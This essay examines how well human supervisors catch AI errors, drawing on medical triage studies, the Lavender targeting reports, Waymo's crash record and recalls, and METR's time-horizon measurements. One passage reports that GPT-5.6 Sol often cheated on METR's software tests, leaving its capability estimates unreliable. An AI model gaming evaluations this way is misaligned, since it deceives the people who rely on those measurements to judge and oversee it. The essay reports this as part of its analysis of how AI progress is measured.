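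Experienced professionals can be misled too. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one group. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

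*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had less reason to check the AI than a nurse who will have to face the patient. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

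### What gets lost between a chatbot and its user

Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache at home usually has no nurse to check the answer, so they have to supervise the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain.

Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers assigned participants either to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Control participants could use whatever method they normally would, and they mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

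| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 45% | No significant difference from model users |

The control group's 45% is an estimate from the published odds ratio. People who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who did not, and no better at deciding where to go.

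The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description from the user. In seven of those, the user later supplied more symptoms, which a doctor would have asked for.

Even more information was lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. A relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations but appeared in about a third of final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 39% were correct, so users did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

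The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room. Neither user could have known that the other had received the opposite advice.

The study took place in 2024, and the models it tested are long out of date. Newer models would probably do better at choosing the right level of care, which the tested models did only 56% of the time even when working alone. But those models could already identify the relevant conditions, so more medical knowledge alone would not have fixed their conversations with participants. The participants were also acting, and a person with a real headache may describe it better, or may panic.

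A developer could easily miss this problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult.

### A triage tool that nurses can overrule

Professionals do not automatically use AI advice well, and a second judgement helps only if it adds something the first lacks. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone. Epocrates summarises a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues in which a model predicted hospital admissions with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for triage nurses. Combining their predictions was no more accurate than using the model alone.

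The best example of useful support is TriageGO, a narrow system that Taylor and colleagues studied in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) describes how it works in three American emergency departments. The software uses a patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the chances of intensive care or death, emergency surgery, and admission. Within seconds, it recommends a triage level based on these estimates and shows its reasons in plain language. The nurse, who sees the patient in person, can choose a different level.

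After the departments adopted the tool, nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%. These patients could go to faster treatment areas. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool.

Moving more patients to the less urgent levels would be dangerous if some of them were emergencies. The published counts are somewhat reassuring, because about 22,700 patients were in the two most urgent levels both before and after the deployment. But similar totals don't show that the right patients were in those levels, and the 2026 evaluation measures money and crowding, not missed emergencies. It is also a before-and-after comparison, and several of its authors work for the tool's vendor. The deployment is good evidence that nurses can work faster with such advice,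 but weaker evidence that their patients are safer.

### Lavender and rapid approval

Lavender is software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to estimate how likely a person was to belong to a militant group. According to Fortune (2024), it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point. In the original report by Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, quoted in Longreads (2024), an intelligence source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The report says that officers knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

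If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) describes the 37,000 people listed as men, so checking that a target was male could have removed very few of these errors. In the formula, *c* was close to zero, so almost all of the machine's errors would have remained.

Even the 10% error rate is uncertain. Ynetnews reports that it came from a random sample, and that the military then approved Lavender for wide use. Elliott writes that, according to the sources, the intelligence unit widened Lavender's search criteria in the first weeks of the war. If the sample was taken before that change, the error rate in use may have been higher.

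The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement Elliott quotes, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, according to The Washington Times (2024). Elliott points out that it did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

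A later Washington Post investigation, carried by NZ Herald, supports parts of both accounts. It found that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. But two people said the military had required two human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation. Senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could not know which ones needed more scrutiny. The military replied that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools had reduced harm to civilians.

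The volume of work explains why checks might shrink. The Post describes about 300 soldiers working around the clock to produce targets. If they had split 37,000 names evenly and done nothing but vet them, each soldier would have needed about six hours at three minutes per name, or about 51 twelve-hour shifts at five hours per name.

Elliott makes a similar point about lawyers. In the first 100 hours, the air force struck 3,600 targets, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time. Each lawyer would then have about 17 minutes per target, which might be enough to update a well-documented file but hardly to investigate a new one. A former military lawyer replied in a comment on the article that a lawyer does not have to review every target, and that Elliott should have been more cautious about unnamed sources.

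If the reports of 20-second approvals are right, the main explanation may be that commanders decided to accept the machine's errors, rather than that officers trusted it too much (automation bias). Training an officer to be more sceptical would change little if the officer is under orders to check only whether the target is male.

### Khlaaf's argument

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that putting a person in charge does not make an unreliable model fit for choosing targets. Her argument has three premises:

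1. Anthropic itself considers its models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.
2. Often the only difference between such a weapon and a system that recommends targets is the person who approves the attack.
3. Automation bias is likely to affect that person's judgement.

She concludes that the models are not reliable enough for targeting advice either. This matters in practice because the US military reportedly chose targets in the 2026 war against Iran with help from its Maven Smart System, which Savage Minds says incorporates Claude. Kahn and colleagues write that the system brought information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They also cite an earlier case in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That reduction also leaves far fewer people who could notice a mistake.

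Khlaaf adds that generative AI is often only about 50% accurate. That claim is too broad, since accuracy varies widely between tasks and models, but her argument does not depend on it.

The argument depends most on its third premise. The conclusion follows if automation bias makes human approval nearly worthless, but not if it only makes approval imperfect. The best reply to Khlaaf is that people can catch errors when they have time and independent evidence. Suppose 10% of the buildings that a model identifies as weapons stores are something else. An analyst with two days to check orders new drone footage and asks an informant who has never seen the model's output. If each check exposes 70% of the errors, and the checks fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9% of the recommendations are uncaught errors. But if the model's inputs included the informant's earlier reports, the second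 check may repeat the model's mistake.

The reply therefore applies to slow, well-documented targeting, but it does not refute Khlaaf's conclusion about an officer who approves a list quickly. It also requires the military to show that its officers catch most errors. The AI Now Institute itself holds that a system can be judged only for a specific use, and the time and evidence available to the supervisor are part of that use.

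### Conditions for effective supervision

A supervisor needs enough time for each case, evidence that does not come from the machine, the skill to interpret that evidence, and the authority to say no. Delaying the decision while the supervisor checks it must also be safe. Few settings meet all these conditions.

| Supervisor | Time to check | Independent evidence | While the person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
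| Triage nurse using a scoring tool | Usually minutes | The patient | The patient waits near medical staff |
| Analyst investigating a building | Hours or days | New footage, other sources | The army can usually hold its fire |
| Officer approving a list at speed | Seconds | Little or none | The army can usually hold its fire |
| Chatbot user at home | Depends on the illness | Own symptoms, but little medical knowledge | An emergency may get worse |
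| Driver watching a self-driving car | A second or two | The road ahead | The car keeps moving |

The officer's position is the easiest to improve, because commanders could slow the approvals down, and the driver's is the hardest. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs two and a half seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake travels about 35 metres before the brakes take effect. Having someone behind the wheel does not make a car safe if it relies on that person to react to sudden danger.

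Even well-designed human supervision can fail when the system makes too many recommendations. Unless the software can reliably pick out the unclear cases, a hospital has to limit recommendations to the number its staff can check properly, which gives up some of the speed it bought the system for.

An organisation can also test how well its supervisors catch errors. A hospital could add 200 invented patients to a training version of its triage software, with wrong advice for 20 of them. If the nurses corrected 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and overrode 9 of the 180 correct ones, *c* would be 70% and *w* 5%. With software that errs in 10% of real cases, the remaining error rate would be 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 7.5%, so the nurses would reduce the error rate by only a quarter. Nurses who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do during a night shift, so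 the real error rate could be higher.

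## Showing that fatal errors are rare enough

A hospital can use 200 invented patients to measure errors that happen in one case out of ten. If an error happens once in 10,000 cases, a test of that size will miss it 98% of the time, and if it happens once in 1,000, the test will miss it 82% of the time. A hospital that finds no errors therefore can't tell which of these two rates its system has, or show that the system is safe, though it may well be.

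### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it is used, and one failure doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

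p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a triage program handles 3,000 emergencies without missing any, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate at 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. The 95% means that a program that missed 0.1% of emergencies or more would handle 3,000 without a miss at most 5% of the time.

| Claim | Experience needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| A triage program misses fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000 | 3,000 emergencies |
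| A driverless car kills no more often than human drivers | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

The figure for cars comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study that based it on human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the car's own death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires roughly 96 deaths.

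If the triage program misses one emergency during the test, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and it would need 4,700 emergencies to support the same claim. Even a good system is likely to fail the test. A program with a true miss rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the claimed limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 emergencies without a miss. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true miss rate of no more than about 1 in 60,000.

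The 3,000 emergencies must also differ from one another and be typical of the patients the program will be used on, which rules out running a handful of vignettes repeatedly, as in the ChatGPT Health test. If 1 patient in 100 has an emergency, collecting 3,000 emergencies requires 300,000 patients. Someone then has to find out what happened to the patients the program sent home, because a man who dies at home of a missed heart attack looks like a correct decision in the hospital's records.

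Two papers from 1993 made the original case that this limit applies to software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing could establish failure rates as low as those required in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly by asking what a clean record should lead an open-minded person to expect. If that person starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure, then:

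P(another s hours without a failure) = t ÷ (t + s)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. Anyone claiming better odds needs a reason other than the test to trust the system.

### Other kinds of evidence

Developers can count less serious events, which happen more often. If there are 20 crashes with serious injuries for every fatal one, a car's record on serious injuries becomes informative about 20 times sooner than its record on deaths. Using that record to estimate deaths assumes that the ratio is the same for machines as for people. A car that never bumps into anything in a car park, but occasionally fails to detect a lorry across a fast road, would cause few injuries but have a high ratio of deaths to injuries.

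Simulation is cheap and can repeat scenes that are too dangerous to stage on a road. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, simulated real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software driving one of the cars. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Software that doesn't speed or drink removes many of the causes in advance, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds. Replaying human crashes also can't reveal a crash that only a machine would have. For AI weapons, Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges.

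Stress tests concentrate on rare, difficult conditions. Suppose low sun blinds a car's camera in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian. If the car passes all 3,000 tests in low sun, its failure rate in that condition is probably below 0.1%, so low sun should cause fewer than one failure per 10 million encounters. No developer could have shown that through ordinary driving in a reasonable time. But the argument covers only conditions that someone thought to test. If 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a condition nobody tested, the car might fail every time it occurs, so the tests can't rule out an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

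Redundancy can shorten testing only if developers can count on the systems to fail almost independently. If two systems each fail once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 900 million hours. A developer can test each system to the 30,000-hour level in about 90,000 hours. But a correlation of just 0.01 between their failures raises the joint rate to about once in 3 million hours. Butler and Finelli argued that developers could neither assume nor measure independence for different versions of the same software. Showing that two systems almost never fail together requires watching for joint failures, which takes as long as the test that redundancy was supposed to replace.

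Unlike a test, a formal proof can cover every possible input. An engineer can write down a rule such as "the car must always be able to stop within the clear distance ahead" and prove that the braking software obeys it, provided the sensors report the distance correctly. Such a proof shows that the software meets its specification, but a weapon's specification would have to define a civilian in terms of pixels, which nobody knows how to do. Researchers can prove narrower things about a classifier, for example that slightly changing the brightness of a picture never changes its label. That could also be proved of a classifier that labels a school bus an army truck, because the label could be wrong at every brightness.

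Since none of these methods fully shows that fatal errors are rare enough, developers usually release a system in stages. After *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate is about 3 ÷ *n* per mile. Even at that rate, the next *n* ÷ 10 miles would lead to an average of about 0.3 deaths. The company can drive those miles and check the results before expanding again. Staged release limits the possible harm while evidence accumulates, but people on the first streets bear the risk, and each expansion to new roads brings conditions that the earlier miles didn't include.

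Waiting can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the choice between releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release prevented more harm. The model assumed that the early cars were safer, which is difficult to show.

### The robotaxi record

Waymo's driving system has the fullest public record of any narrow system making life-and-death decisions alone. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are approximate because some are calculated from the published percentages.

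| Type of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

Luck can't explain a gap of this size. After three events, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 7.8, which is 13% of the human figure of 58. The true reduction in serious crashes is probably at least 87%, if the human figure is right and no cases are missing. Some may be missing, because Waymo leaves a crash's severity as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time, and two or three extra cases would roughly double the count.

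The human crash rate depends on how Waymo calculates it. Waymo uses police records for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because every collision involving one of its cars counts in full toward its own rate. An average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe in the comparison.

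About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The more serious objection is that the comparison is with all drivers, including drunk ones, while the British standard is a careful and competent driver. Waymo answers that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover, so there is no local crash rate for them. As a rough adjustment, if alcohol played a part in 30% of the 58 expected crashes, as it does in American road deaths, removing those would leave about 41, still far more than 3. Newer cars also explain little of the difference. In a study with Waymo covering 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven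 cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

All of that analysis was done by Waymo or with its help, although other researchers can check it against the crash reports that federal law requires. The best independent check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles through 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. It also finds 68% fewer crashes of any kind serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) gives those rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

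The IIHS researchers had to judge from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes across all the companies, and a stricter or looser reading would change the result. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The study could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies aren't required to publish their mileage and don't, so outsiders can't tell how safe those companies' cars are.

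### Deaths, and a child in Santa Monica

There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, zero deaths over that distance would only just show that Waymo's cars kill no more often than human drivers do. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test its death rate separately.

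*Data* (2026), a newspaper article on Waymo in Phoenix, found one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, which drove off. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the statistics for human drivers include deaths like this one too, so it has to stay in the count. If it were the only death in all 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the national average for human drivers. That average also includes rural roads and freeways, so it isn't a fair benchmark for city streets. Waymo's cars are probably much less deadly than human drivers, but this is an inference from how rarely anyone is seriously hurt.

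Single crashes can be as hard to interpret as totals. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school. The car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour, a speed at which a car has more than five times the energy it has at 6.

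That comparison starts at the moment the girl appeared. A careful driver might already have been going slower, but the model can't test this because it gives both drivers the same starting speed. In opening an investigation, NHTSA (2026) noted that the incident happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

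### What an update can change

The best-documented case of an update making a safe behaviour unsafe involves Waymo's cars and school buses. American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature had not caused cars to drive past stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

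Waymo recorded the first known school bus violation on 22 September, traced the cause in October, and by 17 November had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars. That speed seems to be a strong advantage of machines, since nobody could retrain that many human drivers in eight weeks, but the violations continued. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of them came after the fix, so NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether it had worked. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

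At least one of the later cases had a different cause, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. Its software then prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The software was right to refer an uncertain case to a person, but the person gave the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

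Waymo argues that human drivers are worse at stopping for school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer mentions more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, where Waymo had about two dozen. Those totals can't be compared without dividing each by the number of times the drivers met a stopped bus. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical AI, and cite research on self-driving cars which found that such measures could mislead and excuse poor reliability. Their objection has some force here, because Waymo's injury figures remained excellent throughout and don't count illegal passes in which the cars hit nobody.

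The same applies to freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out because the company has driven too few miles on them. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides after its cars entered construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a recall over flooded roads, says that on faster roads a car could slow down without stopping even after detecting that a lane might be impassable.

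Waymo's construction-zone problem came back after the company made corrections. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had entered the same closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zones. Vehicles running the same software don't provide independent trials, because whatever misled one of the three cars also misled the others.

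This is consistent with the crash statistics. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. A company's crash rate can fall even as it releases software with a dangerous new behavior, which may not show up in the rate until someone is hurt.

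Waymo combines all its software releases in one total, because dividing the miles would leave too few for each. Suppose a release covers 20 million miles before the next one replaces it. Human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 13, so a release that drove as badly as people would soon be noticeable. But 20 million miles without a death would only put an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles on the release's death rate, and that limit is almost 14 times the human average. Any claim that the current release rarely kills must therefore rely mostly on evidence from older releases.

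Borrowing evidence from an earlier release is reasonable if nothing relevant has changed, but that is hard to establish. In the school-bus case, an old feature that had been harmless caused trouble after a change elsewhere in the system. A developer can test a new release on thousands of recorded scenes, which catches many such problems, but the other drivers in a recording don't react to the new software's actions.

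This problem is worse for hospitals that use general-purpose models. A hospital that sees 10 emergencies a day needs 300 days to see 3,000. If its supplier changes the model every three months, the hospital sees about 900 emergencies with each version, so it can show at best that a version's miss rate is below about 1 in 300. It could pool its results with other hospitals, or insist on keeping one version for a year and give up a year of improvements.

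### What carries over to medicine and war

Waymo could build this record because its cars repeat the same task millions of times, federal rules require it to report crashes, and police keep comparable records of crashes by human drivers. Much of this is possible in medicine. Emergency departments see enough patients, and a group of hospitals could agree on what counts as a miss and follow up everyone the software sent home. The hospitals would have to track those patients down, a step that recording car crashes doesn't require.

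War provides almost none of the evidence needed to show that fatal errors are rare enough. An army may use a weapon a few hundred times in one campaign, in conditions that won't recur, and afterwards there is often nobody to establish whether the dead were soldiers. If no one records wrongful attacks, the error rate can't be estimated from the number of uses without a recorded error. There is also no established human error rate to compare with.

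The enemy causes a further problem, because the rule of three assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose a drone identifies 3,000 vehicles on a test range without an error. The enemy then discovers that a certain pattern of tape makes the software mistake an ambulance for a rocket launcher, and has good reason to use it wherever a strike on an ambulance would embarrass the drone's owners. The error rate in the field now depends on how often the enemy uses the tape. Waymo's cars encounter careless people on the road, but hardly anyone deliberately tries to make them kill someone.

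Cummings nevertheless prefers rigorous testing to a ban on AI in weapons, and wants countries to agree on standard ways of evaluating such weapons. She considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, where predictability is critical. Her test ranges would help most with weapons that do a narrow task and target objects. An army can test an interceptor against hundreds of drones over empty ground and record every hit and miss. For a weapon that has to tell civilians from soldiers, testers can use actors and dummies, but they can include only the disguises and accidents they have thought of. Once the enemy finds a trick that works, the developer has to change the software quickly and send soldiers a version that has hardly been tested.

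## Whether the gap is expected to close

Every error rate given so far was measured on one version of one system, and developers replace versions every few months. A weakness measured this year may be gone next year, depending on how quickly models come to make fewer mistakes, which is harder to measure than how quickly they learn to do difficult things.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability. METR pays skilled professionals to do timed tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time.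 The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve drops to 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The hours indicate how hard a task is, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

The time horizons of AI models, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could do tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview later scored at least 16 hours. The horizons for an 80% success rate are much shorter. A METR analysis implies about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, and in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing about 4 hours for Mythos Preview.

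When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but every 4.3 months since 2023. Counting only from 2024, the doubling time was under 3 months.

The newest figures are also the least certain. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. People have timed only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours.

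GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it often cheated. METR (2026) estimated its 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

The trend is less sensitive to errors in the human task times than the individual time horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for such errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3.

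A 50% or even an 80% success rate is of little interest for life-and-death decisions. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single faulty task could distort the result. By the rule of three, showing 99% success at one task length would take about 300 different tasks without a failure, which is more than METR has across all lengths. METR still expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate.

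### Estimating the 99% horizon

If METR is right about that, the missing horizons can be estimated. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest way to do it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. This is the earlier formula for chains of steps, with minutes in place of steps. If λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is:

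S(t) = e^(−λt)

Setting S(t) equal to *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

T(p) = −ln(p) ÷ λ

Dividing one horizon by another removes λ:

T(p) ÷ T(50%) = ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

The 99% horizon is 0.01005 ÷ 0.693, or about 1/69, of the 50% horizon. Since horizons double at a steady rate, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 6.1 doublings (log₂ 69) after the 50% horizon does.

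| Success rate | Horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Delay if horizons double every 4.3 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2.7 | 12 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 26 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 41 months | 66 months |
| 99.999% | 1/69,300 | 16.1 | 69 months | 113 months |

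Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about 3.3 doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete, or 14 to 23 months. Opus 4.6 could do half of METR's 12-hour tasks in February 2026. Under this projection, a successor would do 99% of them sometime between April 2028 and September 2029, and 99.9% between July 2029 and August 2031.

These dates look precise, but they rest on an assumption that Ord himself has since given up.

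### Other curves

An analysis by Hamilton (2026) changed Ord's mind. Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the failure rate may rise or fall as a task goes on:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here *s* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, as Ord had assumed, and falls over time if *k* is below 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, and Ord accepts in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that most cluster around 0.6. The figure for people is about 0.37.

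If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, then for a given 50% horizon more of the failures come early. AI systems therefore fail more often on short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and less often on very long ones.

Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another alternative, which treats the model and the task as opponents, like two rated chess players. If the model's strength is its 50% horizon, T(50%), and the task's strength is its length, t, the chance that the model completes the task is T(50%) ÷ [T(50%) + t]. The three formulas give quite different results for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

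| Assumed curve | 99% horizon | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 10 minutes | 26–43 months |
| Task as opponent | 7 minutes | 29–46 months |
| Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | 37 seconds | 44–71 months |

METR uses a curve from the same family as Hilton's, but lets its steepness vary from model to model. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's type of curve, and that the data don't show which to use. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

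METR also found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, a problem that may matter more for short, urgent decisions. To measure the effect of these failures, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

METR also tried a version in which a model fails at least 1 task in 200, however short the tasks are, partly because some research suggests that people fail trivial tasks about that often. This version predicted success on unfamiliar tasks about as well as the original. If models do have such a minimum error rate, there is no task length at which they succeed 99.9% of the time, and the estimates of 9 and 16 doublings don't apply. Longer horizons wouldn't change that. Developers would have to lower the minimum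 error rate itself, and METR's trend doesn't show how fast they are doing so.

### What the curves can't show

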